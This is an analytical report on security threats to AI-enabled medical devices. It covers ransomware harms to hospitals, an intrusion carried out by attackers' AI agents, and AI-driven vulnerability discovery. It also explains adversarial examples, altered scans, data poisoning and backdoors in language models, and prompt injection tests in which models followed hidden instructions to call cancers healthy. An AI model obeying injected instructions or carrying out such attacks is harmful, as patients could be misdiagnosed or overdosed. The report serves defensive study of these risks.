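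The same product had a Class II recall in 2025 for a programming mistake. According to CDPH, California's public health department, some versions miscalculated how strongly tissue takes up a radioactive tracer in PET/CT scans, but only on the days when the clocks change. The calculation depends on how long the tracer has been decaying. A common tracer loses half its radioactivity in about 110 minutes, so a one-hour error could make the result about 46% too high or 32% too low. Like the clock error, an intruder could leave a doctor with wrong information about a tumor, but the intruder could choose the patient and the date instead of being limited to scans from two days a year.

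GE HealthCare had two similar recalls in 2026. One covered viewing software with a vulnerability that could let someone manipulate data or disrupt the system (The HIPAA Journal, *FDA Issues Recall Notice for GE HealthCare Centricity Universal Viewer*). The other covered 24 CT systems, and the FDA gave its root cause as software design (Iversen, 2026, *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*). Software design is also the largest category in the study of recall causes described earlier, so the study's total for that category may combine security weaknesses with ordinary bugs.

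These recalls cover only some of the known weaknesses. Mitra and colleagues cite a study that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products from 117 companies. Someone had already published a working exploit for 160 of the vulnerabilities. Most of the 993 were in health IT applications rather than in equipment that touches a patient.

Mitra and colleagues also read the public summaries that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices had submitted to the FDA. In more than 65% of them, the manufacturer either did not explain how it had assessed security risks or described methods the researchers considered inadequate. No summary from before 2014 mentioned a security assessment. A company may have done an assessment without describing it in a public summary, so these figures probably overstate how often companies neglected to do one properly.

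### The attack on Elekta's cloud service

The 2021 ransomware attack on Elekta disrupted cancer treatment because the company supplies radiotherapy equipment and software. Such an attack can make an undamaged treatment machine unusable if staff lose access to the patient's treatment plan and the record of doses already given.

Patients usually receive radiotherapy as a series of small doses over several weeks, and a long gap gives surviving tumor cells time to multiply. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of attacks on health care organizations. One described five patients whose radiotherapy was interrupted by a 2021 attack in Ireland, which put them at risk of poorer tumor control. These cases show how an outage like Elekta's could harm patients, but they don't show how many patients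 the Elekta outage harmed.

Manufacturers may struggle to find weaknesses in other companies' cloud services before criminals do. Chase and colleagues note that a device maker can test the security of these services only within the limits the provider sets.

### The intrusion through MONAI Label

MONAI Label is open-source software that research teams use to mark up medical scans and train imaging models. In September 2026, attackers used a previously unknown flaw in it to take full control of a university server in East Asia. Amazon's security researchers disclosed the attack in November (The Hacker News, *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software*, 2026). They linked it to China with moderate confidence but did not establish that a government was responsible.

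The human operator gave AI agents a list of targets and a goal, and the agents chose the methods and did most of the work. Infobae's *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico* (2026) reports that the agents first tried for about 16 hours to take over a database at one university and failed. In another operation, they tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords without success. Once they turned to MONAI Label, they went from exploring the software to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. They gained full control in a later session.

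The software made this easier because it did not require a login by default. Its maintainers added a fix to the source code in October, but had not released a version that included it when The Hacker News published its article on November 21.

Amazon did not report any theft of patient images or data. The server was a research system, not a medical device in use on patients. But an intruder who controls a server like this one could alter the scans or labels that developers use to train a device's AI model, though nobody has reported that these attackers did so.

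### Deaths during ransomware attacks

The evidence of harm is much stronger for ransomware attacks on hospitals than for attacks on particular devices. Ransomware attacks are also common. Forescout counted 461 public claims of ransomware attacks on health care providers worldwide from January to August 2026, according to Help Net Security. These claims are mostly the criminals' own announcements, so some may be false, and the count omits attacks that nobody announced.

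In *Hacked to Pieces* (2026), Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay linked a database of US ransomware attacks to records from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), attacked hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week. Among patients already in the hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%.

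The same researchers explain the method in an earlier working paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces*, which covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021. A simple comparison of patients before and during an attack would be misleading. Patients who are still in the hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, whether or not there is an attack. The researchers therefore subtracted the difference found at hospitals that were not under attack:

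effect = (D₁ − D₀ at attacked hospitals) − (D₁ − D₀ at comparison hospitals)

Suppose that at attacked hospitals, the death rate is 7% among patients in the hospital on the day of the attack and 4% among patients discharged in the weeks before it. At comparison hospitals, the rates for the same dates are 6% and 4%. The difference is 3 percentage points at attacked hospitals and 2 at comparison hospitals, so the effect of the attack is one extra death per 100 patients.

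The working paper compared attacked hospitals separately with other hospitals in the same state and with hospitals that were attacked later. The ranges in the table show how much the results differed between the two comparisons.

| Patients at attacked hospitals | Extra deaths per 100 patients | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| In the hospital when an attack began | 0.8–1.2 | 21–36% |
| In the hospital when one of the 31 most severe attacks began | 1.3–1.9 | 36–55% |
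| Black patients in the hospital when an attack began | 2.2–2.3 | 62–73% |
| Admitted during the first week of an attack | 0.4–0.5 | 13–15% |

The lowest estimate in the first row was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. However, the increase was larger during severe attacks, as one would expect if the disruption was causing the deaths. The last row is harder to interpret because hospitals under attack send some patients elsewhere, which changes who is admitted.

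The working paper found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died during attacks may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway. An effect lasting a few days may also be hard to detect over a longer period. According to Straw and colleagues, the researchers estimated that attacks caused 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. The estimate leaves out most younger patients.

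Imaging accounts for most AI-enabled devices, and Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week, the largest drop of any type of outpatient service. But none of this evidence isolates the effect of losing an AI-enabled device.

The evidence from neighboring hospitals is mixed. McGlave and colleagues found that these hospitals took in most of the displaced patients without an increase in deaths. Straw and colleagues cite a study in which the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near one that was under attack. The sample may have been small, since 4.5% could mean one survivor among 22 patients. A single attack can also be much worse than the average across 74 attacks.

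The 2017 WannaCry attack infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service and led to diverted ambulances and canceled operations, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that affected hospitals scored about seven points higher on a mortality index for that year. This is weak evidence that WannaCry caused deaths, because the study was about data sharing and hospitals that were easier to infect may have differed in other ways that affect mortality.

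### Individual deaths and the Synnovis attack

In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in London. Straw and colleagues report that the attack led to 170 incidents of patient harm, involving canceled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death. King's College Hospital's parent organization said in 2025 that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

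Other deaths have a weaker link to an attack. News outlets attributed a woman's death in Germany in 2020 to an attack that delayed her emergency care, but prosecutors later could not show that the delay caused her death. In the United States, a lawsuit over an infant's death during a ransomware attack ended in a settlement, which does not establish the cause either.

Straw and colleagues' overall count of 316 "patient-level harms" also needs careful interpretation. Of these, 132 came from published studies and 184 from Reddit posts, in which staff and patients describe events that outsiders cannot easily check. The count includes disruptions that clinicians on the team judged to be a risk to safety. In ISO 14971 terms, many of these disruptions are hazardous situations, which may not have injured anyone.

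All of these deaths followed attacks on organizations. None of the attacks on particular devices described here is confirmed to have injured a patient. Straw and colleagues' review cannot rule out such an injury elsewhere, because it covers only attacks on health care organizations and would exclude, for example, tampering with a single patient's insulin pump at home.

### AI has made flaws cheaper to find

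Experts used to need a long time to find unknown flaws that attackers could exploit. In November 2026, Forescout published a test of how cheaply someone could find such flaws with generally available AI models. The test covered ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device send and receive data over a network. Many manufacturers can build the same stack into their products, so one flaw may affect medical devices, factory equipment and office printers.

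Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes how the system worked:

1. Scanning software flagged code that resembled known kinds of mistakes, using 32 rules based on Forescout's earlier investigations.
2. AI agents examined whether an attacker could reach the suspect code and take advantage of it.
3. The system tried to run the software and trigger the problem, with researchers guiding it where necessary.

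The process produced 362 initial findings, or 312 without duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, of which 66 were new. About half of the new ones were high or critical severity. The models cost roughly $1,200 to $2,300 to run, or about $12 to $23 per confirmed vulnerability.

The full cost was higher because people spent about 80 hours checking the results of about 10 hours of automated analysis. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time would cost $8,000, several times as much as the models. The estimate also leaves out the work of building the system. Forescout compared the 90 hours with about nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier project covered 14 stacks, including seven of the ten in the new study, but the saving in time is still very large.

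The system found only 33 of the 82 known vulnerabilities that the researchers used as a check, and it was worse at detecting faulty logic than memory errors. A manufacturer therefore can't conclude that its software is safe just because such a system finds no flaws in it.

These abilities are improving quickly. In Forescout's earlier tests, 55% of AI models failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop a working attack. In its 2026 tests, every model completed the research tasks and half could produce a working attack on their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. The MONAI Label intrusion shows that attackers already use AI in this way.

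Defenders can use the same methods. Forescout reported 54 of the new vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers, and several projects have released fixes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon model found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide, according to *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026). Whether patients benefit depends on how quickly a fix reaches the devices.

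### Devices that are hard to patch

Hospitals keep infusion pumps, ventilators and patient monitors for years. Updating one may require new software from the manufacturer, recertification or new hardware. Help Net Security's *The devices winning the race to get hacked in 2026* (2026) puts the share of outdated Windows systems in health care at 35%, which rose after Microsoft ended support for Windows 10.

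Old software becomes more dangerous as flaws get easier to find, even if nobody changes the code. Suppose a hospital bought a scanner in 2020 and plans to use it until 2035. In 2020, an attacker might have needed months of expert work to find a flaw in its networking code. By 2035, an attacker can search the same code with much better tools. The manufacturer may have reasonably judged the flaw too hard to find in its original safety assessment, but that judgment may be wrong by the time the hospital retires the scanner.

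The risk also depends on how long a vulnerability goes unrepaired after it is discovered. If a manufacturer takes three months to release a fix and a hospital takes another three to install it, the device is exposed for six months. If the manufacturer has gone out of business and the hospital keeps the device for five more years, it is exposed for all five. Forescout found seven further vulnerabilities specific to one such product, a wireless access point from a company that had closed, so there was no supplier left to fix them.

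Forescout recommends isolating unpatchable equipment from the rest of the network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours*. Forescout also advises switching off network services that a device does not need and asking suppliers before a purchase how long they will support the device. An old ventilator that works on its own is easier to isolate than many AI-enabled devices. Stroke-alert software, for example, has to receive scans and send messages to doctors, so a hospital can block only its other connections.

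## Attacks on the learned model and its data

The attacks described so far mostly target the computers and networks around a model. An attacker can also exploit how the model works, for example by altering an image too slightly for anyone to notice or by tampering with the model's training data. The software then runs as built but still gives the output the attacker wanted.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What changes | What comes out |
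|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | One input, plus some knowledge of the model or a similar one | Many pixels or values, each very slightly | A wrong answer about an image that looks normal |
| False data injection | A sensor, or the link between it and the model | The measurements | A wrong prediction or dose |
| Altered scan | The scan on its way to the archive or the model | The anatomy that the scan shows | A wrong diagnosis by the model, the doctor or both |
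| Data poisoning | Part of the training data or reference documents | What the model learns or looks up | Errors that can affect many patients |
| Prompt injection | Some text or an image that a language model processes | The instructions the model follows | An answer the attacker chose |

An intrusion like those in the previous section can provide the necessary control, but some of these attacks do not require one.

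### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gives a wrong output. Tiny changes can be enough because a model combines evidence from a very large number of pixels. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

Suppose that an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A score above zero means disease. The attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the score, but they all push in the same direction:

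10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

Random noise of the same size pushes the score up at about half the pixels and down at the others, so most of the effect cancels out. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels:

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

The attacker's change therefore has 100 times the effect of noise, even though it moves no pixel any further. If the score is the log-odds of disease, an image with a score of −0.5 has a predicted risk of 38%. Noise barely changes that risk, while the attack raises it to 62%, so a model that copes well with noisy scans can still be easy to attack. The difference grows with the size of the image, and with a million pixels the attack would have 1,000 times the effect of noise.

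Modern image models are not linear, but over small changes they behave much as if they were. This explanation comes from early work by Goodfellow and colleagues, which Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, summarize. In place of fixed weights, the attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how much the model's error would grow if each pixel became slightly brighter. The simplest method takes a single step:

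altered image = original image + ε × sign of the gradient

Here ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Stronger methods take many smaller steps, recalculate the gradient at each step, and limit each pixel's total change to ε.

The attacker needs a copy of the model to calculate the gradient. Researchers call an attack that uses such a copy a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no copy but can prepare the image on a similar model and rely on the change to mislead the target as well, which is known as transfer.

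Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues applied these methods to medicine in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). They built three models similar to well-known published ones, one each to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. White-box and black-box attacks both succeeded against all three. They noted that most successful medical image models started from one of a few public networks, which makes it easier for attacks to transfer between models.

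The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites more recent tests in which an ε of 0.004, about one step on a scale of 256 shades of gray, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammography and 6.4% on MRI. According to *LatAtk*, which proposes a newer attack, Ma and colleagues found that smaller changes can fool a model on medical images than on everyday photographs. But they also found the altered images easy to detect, because much of the change fell outside the diseased area. Newer methods try to avoid detection by concentrating the changes on the lesion.

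Curl and colleagues tested seven networks with seven attack methods on four sets of medical images. When they prepared an attack on one convolutional network (a long-established type of image model) and tried it on another, the second network's error rate ranged from 52.8% on chest X-rays to 95.4% on skin lesions. When they transferred attacks from one transformer (a newer type) to another, the range was 84.5% to 100%.

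These figures are probably weak evidence about medical products. The networks had been trained on everyday photographs but not on the medical images, and Curl and colleagues counted every wrong answer after the change as a successful attack. A network that has never learned to recognize skin lesions would get many of them wrong even without an attack. This may also explain why the success rate barely correlated with the size of the change.

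The spread of downloadable medical models makes white-box attacks more practical. In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) used MedGemma, a model for medical text and images, to alter images, then tested them on other models, including proprietary ones. Defenses are also improving. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports very high detection rates for a method that slightly disturbs an image and measures how much the prediction changes.

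### False data injection

Injected glucose readings don't have to be close to the true ones, because a patient rarely has a second source to compare them with.

The earlier finding that 11 of 15 AI-enabled devices were susceptible comes from an analysis, not from recorded attacks. Mitra and colleagues identified each device's type of model, looked for published attacks on that type, and then checked for known weaknesses in the equipment that could supply false data.

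The first step was often a guess, since manufacturers disclose little about their models. Mitra and colleagues marked the model type as a best guess for seven of the 15 devices. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis by members of the same group, covered 20 devices and sometimes listed a different model type. It listed the diabetes app BlueStar as using a convolutional network, while Mitra and colleagues guessed a method based on decision trees. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that a published attack on a type of model does not prove that a particular product is vulnerable.

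Some possible attacks do not require breaking into a computer. One product on the 2024 list measures pulse and breathing with a camera. Elnawawy and colleagues point to research in which invisible infrared light interfered with self-driving cars' cameras, and suggest that someone near the patient could interfere with the product's camera in the same way.

Elnawawy and colleagues also tested an attack on a system that predicts a patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead to help choose an insulin dose. They wanted to study Dreamed Advisor Pro, an FDA-authorized product, but its model is confidential, so they used a published prediction model instead. The data came from six people with type 1 diabetes, whose sensors recorded glucose about every five minutes for eight weeks.

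In this scenario, the attacker uses a known Bluetooth weakness to change readings as they travel from the sensor to the phone. The attacker can also compromise the phone to see the patient's meals and insulin doses, but cannot change them. The attacker wants the model to predict high glucose when the patient's level is normal or low, so that the system recommends unnecessary insulin.

A software tool searched for false readings that would achieve this while staying within plausible limits. The limits were 125 to 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and 180 to 499 mg/dL after a meal, when glucose normally rises. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the patients.

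| Actual glucose | Predicted as high while fasting | Predicted as high after a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67–100% | 44–98% |
| Low | 72–100% | 28–100% |

The attack was harder after meals because it had to push the prediction further. Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that some patients were harder to attack because their longer or more varied records had produced a more robust model.

The experiment supports the claim that false readings can cause such a model to make wrong predictions, but it does not show that the vulnerability comes from the learned model. A model that predicts high glucose from high readings is working correctly. The dose formula described earlier would fail in the same way, recommending 3.75 units to a patient who needs none if given a false reading of 250. The experiment also tested only the model's predictions, not whether a dose limit or a cautious patient would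 have prevented an overdose.

Because the model uses a series of readings along with meals and doses, an attacker may have to falsify data for some time and keep it consistent with the rest, which is easier if the attacker can see the other data. An engineer who assesses the phone alone might consider a weakness that only reveals data to be minor, but combined with a weak Bluetooth link, it could help someone cause an overdose.

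Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) automated part of this kind of analysis in *SAMD*. Their tool extracts the technologies a device uses from its documents, searches a public database for known vulnerabilities, and uses a language model to describe how an attacker could exploit them to send false data to the device's model. They tried it on five FDA-cleared products, including d-Nav. About 63% of the vulnerabilities it retrieved were relevant. Another language model scored the attack descriptions at 95.3% for accuracy, but nobody carried out the attacks on the devices.

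### Altered scans

An altered scan that shows false anatomy can mislead a doctor as well as a model, unlike an adversarial example, which looks normal to a doctor. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with CT scans of the lungs. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one model learns to produce fake images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the first model could replace a small part of a scan with a realistic tumor, or a real tumor with healthy-looking tissue.

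Three radiologists then read a mix of real and altered scans without knowing about the attack. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumor and found no cancer in about 95% of those with a tumor removed. After learning of the attack, the radiologists still misjudged most of the altered scans in a new set. An AI model for lung cancer screening also misclassified altered scans.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could get the necessary access. With a hospital's permission, they connected a small device to its radiology network and intercepted scans. The study is still a laboratory demonstration, because no patient's diagnosis depended on the altered images. Its sample of three radiologists is also small. But it is stronger evidence than an analysis of documents, because it tested the altered scans on practicing doctors and the route of access in a working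 hospital.

Removing a tumor from a scan could delay treatment until the cancer has spread, while adding one could lead to an unnecessary biopsy or operation. Having a doctor check the device's output against the same altered scan offers little protection. Comparing the scan with an earlier one or with an independent test would help more.

Later work has made such changes easier to detect by computer. *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues, 2024) reported average AUROCs of 0.90 for detecting added tumors and 0.96 for removed ones in CT and MRI scans. Those are good results for a detector trained without examples of the forgeries, but it could still raise many false alarms in a hospital where almost every scan is genuine.

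### Data poisoning

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to make the resulting model misbehave. The attacker needs no access to the device or to any patient's data, and can act long before the product goes on sale. Poisoning can change a model's answers on a whole subject, or it can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a particular phrase or a mark on an image.

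**Medical misinformation.** Alber and colleagues (2025) tested how much false medical text it takes to affect a language model by adding AI-generated misinformation to the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with false claims about vaccines. That is 0.001% of the text, or about 2,000 articles. Harmful output rose by 4.8%.

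The rise is modest, but the attack was cheap, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the poisoned models performed as well as before on standard benchmarks. An attacker could place the text on websites shortly before an automated program collects pages for training. NYU Langone, where the research team works, describes how invisible code on a web page could hide a fake article from human readers. One of the team's examples was a fabricated study claiming that surgeons can safely open a patient's skull without anesthesia.

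**The number of poisoned documents.** A larger training set does not necessarily protect a model from poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the main experiments, the trigger only made the model produce gibberish, which is much easier to notice than a plausible but wrong dose. The study did not test medical advice.

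Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, studied a later stage, fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model to a particular task. They fine-tuned models on answers about real patients' notes, after deliberately making some of the answers harmful.

| Recommendations by GPT-4o | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
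|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| An MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

Poisoning the model's drug advice again barely changed its general medical knowledge. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the poisoned model answered 80.2% correctly, compared with 80.8% for the clean version.

But Yang and colleagues needed to poison a far larger share of the data than 250 documents in a huge collection. Their attack grew stronger as the poisoned share increased, and for some tasks the effect leveled off only when about three-quarters of the examples were poisoned. This is probably because they wanted the model to give harmful advice for patients of every kind, while clean examples about similar patients trained it to give correct answers. Clean data doesn't counteract a rare trigger in this way because the trigger doesn't appear in it. An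 attacker who controls most of a fine-tuning set is probably an insider or a supplier, whereas almost anyone can publish a few hundred web pages.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. It describes a hypothetical insider who adds 250 images to a training set of a million (0.025%) so that the model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. The errors would look like the uneven performance that often has innocent causes, so it might be years before anyone suspected tampering.

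Abtahi and colleagues also worry about federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. Each hospital sends only model updates, which protects privacy but makes it harder to trace a harmful update to its source. The researchers describe their scenarios as "not documented incidents", and their estimates of detection time, commonly 6 to 12 months, are also projections.

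A device that keeps learning in use gives an attacker more opportunities. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that hospitals often use the same equipment to collect data from many patients. Someone who controlled that equipment for long enough could poison the data for the next round of training. Chase and colleagues add that an adaptive model may not undergo the checks against a fixed test set that could reveal the poisoning. An intruder who could also alter the test set, perhaps through a server like the one in the MONAI Label attack, could hide the damage from those checks.

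**Poisoned reference documents.** Some language models look up documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who tampers with those documents can change the answers without touching the training data. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this with altered radiology reports. In one example, a report of a normal chest X-ray was changed to describe a mildly enlarged heart and slight cloudiness at the base of both lungs. Such vague findings are common in real reports, so a person checking the collection could easily overlook the change. Unlike poisoning of the training data, this attack ends once someone removes the false documents.

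### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model processes, and the model follows them. This works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the patient's documents as one stream of text or images. Conventional software can keep commands separate from data, but Chase and colleagues note that prompts effectively act as code in a language model. A sentence in a referral letter can therefore have the same effect as an instruction from the developer.

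Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested prompt injection on models that process both images and text. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue samples. They added an instruction to name the organ but call it healthy, placing it in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image before it. Some of the written instructions were tiny or so faint that a person would probably miss them.

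| Model | Cancers missed without the attack | Cancers missed with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint text worked about as well as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core but less well on the two Claude models. An instruction in the preceding image was also less effective. Asking a second copy of the model to look for malicious content did not solve the problem.

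All four models date from 2024, and they missed many cancers even without an attack, so no hospital should have relied on them for diagnosis. The results show that the method can work, but not how often it would succeed against current models. Newer versions were not reliably safer in Yang and colleagues' tests. With malicious instructions in the prompt, GPT-4o recommended a dangerous drug combination for 61% of patients, compared with 1% without them, and Llama 3.3 did worse overall than the older Llama 2 models. These tests gave the attacker more control over the prompt than someone who can only slip a sentence into a patient's record would have.

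Yang and colleagues found that the malicious prompts largely failed against one model, PMC-Llama, which is specialized in medicine. It recommended dangerous combinations for only 11% of patients, because it was bad at following any kind of instruction. Poisoned fine-tuning raised the figure to 74%. Developers therefore cannot protect a model simply by making it worse at following instructions, because it needs that ability to be useful.

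*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf. An attacker can inject a prompt at any time during use, and may need only one clinical note or web page to do it. So far this risk mostly concerns clinical software not on the FDA's list.

### Are these attacks realistic?

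The main objection is that an attacker who can change the pixels of a scan can often do something simpler, such as replacing the whole scan, editing the report or encrypting the archive. None of these requires a copy of the model or any knowledge of machine learning. Ransomware is also a proven way for criminals to get money from a hospital, while causing a subtly wrong diagnosis earns them nothing.

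The attacker may be the person who is supposed to supply the model's input. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of billing fraud, which they describe as already widespread. One estimate put the cost of US medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. If an insurer paid for a procedure only when a model confirmed the diagnosis from an image, a dishonest clinic could alter its own images without breaking into anything. A company running a drug trial might have a similar motive if a model measured whether tumors had shrunk, since a successful cancer drug can earn more than a billion dollars within a few years.

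These incentives are real, but a model that an insurer uses only to approve payments is not a medical device. Patients could still suffer if a clinic performed an unnecessary procedure to collect the money. Dishonest providers also have an easier method, which Finlayson and colleagues themselves describe. They can bill for a more serious diagnosis than the patient has.

The second reply is that a slightly altered image is harder to detect than another patient's scan. Retinas, chests and skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could catch a clinic that repeatedly submitted another patient's scan by comparing each image with the patient's earlier ones or searching for duplicates. An altered image still matches the right patient. If the attacker chooses borderline cases, on which specialists disagree, even an expert review may not expose the fraud.

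Medical staff take images from standard positions with standard settings, which weakens critics' argument that adversarial examples rarely work outside the laboratory because lighting and camera angles keep changing.

The third reply is that many inputs come from outside the hospital. Clusmann and colleagues point out that patients often bring scans from other clinics on a disc, and that a malicious browser extension could change a prompt before it reaches the company that runs the model. In these cases, an attacker can influence the input but may lack the access needed for simpler attacks, such as editing the hospital's records or locking its servers.

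The objection is therefore strongest against adversarial examples from an intruder who already controls the hospital's systems. It is much weaker against prompt injection and the poisoning of public training data, because the attacker may need only a document or a few hundred web pages. It hardly applies to false data injection, which is itself a simple attack. Changing a glucose reading from 90 to 250 takes no knowledge of the model and could harm the patient directly.

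None of the studies discussed here documents a confirmed attack of these kinds on the learned model of a marketed device. Elnawawy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had reported a real attack on a glucose management system like the one they studied. Sebin and Karaman Sebin caution that experiments with adversarial images can identify hazards without showing that patients have been harmed in routine care. The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but weaker evidence than it would be for ransomware, where attackers reveal the attack by demanding payment. A cancer missed because someone altered the image would look like any other false negative unless an investigator could compare the image with the original scan.

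## Why an adversary changes the estimate of risk

A failing sensor and an intruder can cause the same insulin overdose, but a manufacturer can't estimate their probabilities in the same way. Splitting the probability of harm into P1 and P2 works best when hazardous situations arise by chance and at a fairly steady rate, but an attacker can choose when they arise and which patients they affect.

| | Accident | Attack |
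|---|---|---|
| How the failing input arises | By chance, among ordinary patients and readings | Someone looks for it or creates it |
| Whether past frequency predicts the future | Often, if the device and its patients stay similar | Poorly, because the rate depends on people's motives, skills and tools |
| Whether failures are independent | Often, for parts that wear out | Often not, because one intrusion can reach many devices |
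| Whether the cause adapts to fixes | No | Yes, an attacker can try another route |
| Whether the cause hides | Only by coincidence | Sometimes on purpose |

### Choosing the cases a model gets wrong

Suppose a model that reads skin photographs errs on 5% of test cases. If the patients resemble the test cases, about five in every 100 will get a wrong answer. But someone who wants a wrong answer can try one photograph after another until the model makes a mistake. The chance of finding at least one mistake in n tries is

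1 − 0.95^n

If a model has a 5% chance of misclassifying each new photograph, an attacker's chance of finding at least one error is 40% after 10 tries, 90% after 45 and 99% after 90. If the model always gives the same output for the same image, the attacker can then keep submitting a misclassified photograph, and the model's error rate will be 100% on those submissions while remaining 5% on the test cases.

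*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls this the test set attack. Unlike the pixel changes described earlier, this attack requires no knowledge of machine learning. A slightly more active version is also easy. The researchers drew a line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits and submitted them to a model that was then among the best at resisting small pixel changes. They typically needed six tries to find an error.

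Such a search may succeed even when the error rate is very low. The same paper cites an experiment in which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million test cases. The data were artificial, so the result does not show how hard the search would be with X-rays.

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes automated agents that start with a health question and a correct or safe answer, then keep rewording the question to make a language model fail. Across 15 models, scores were high on fixed benchmarks but reliability was low under this kind of testing. The failure rate depends partly on how hard the agents try, so it does not measure how often ordinary patients would get bad advice.

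An attacker must also be able to try many cases. An app that anyone can download may allow unlimited attempts, while software that accepts images only from a hospital's own scanner allows very few.

Making a model harder to attack can make it less accurate for ordinary patients. Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors of *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argues that developers should weigh the two according to how often they expect an attacker to be present. If q is the share of inputs that come from attackers,

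average error = (1 − q) × ordinary error + q × error under attack

A standard model might have an error rate of 5% on ordinary cases and 95% under attack, while a hardened one has rates of 8% and 50%. The hardened model then has the lower average error only if attackers supply more than about 6% of inputs. In a real comparison that the paper reproduces, the threshold was 7.1%. Few hospitals would see attacks on that scale, so the standard model would probably be safer for their patients. However, the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that the choice of model doesn't affect how many people attack it.

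### Why past attacks are a poor guide

FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), states that historical data and modeling cannot be used to quantify the likelihood of a security incident. The agency wants manufacturers to consider instead how easily someone could exploit each weakness.

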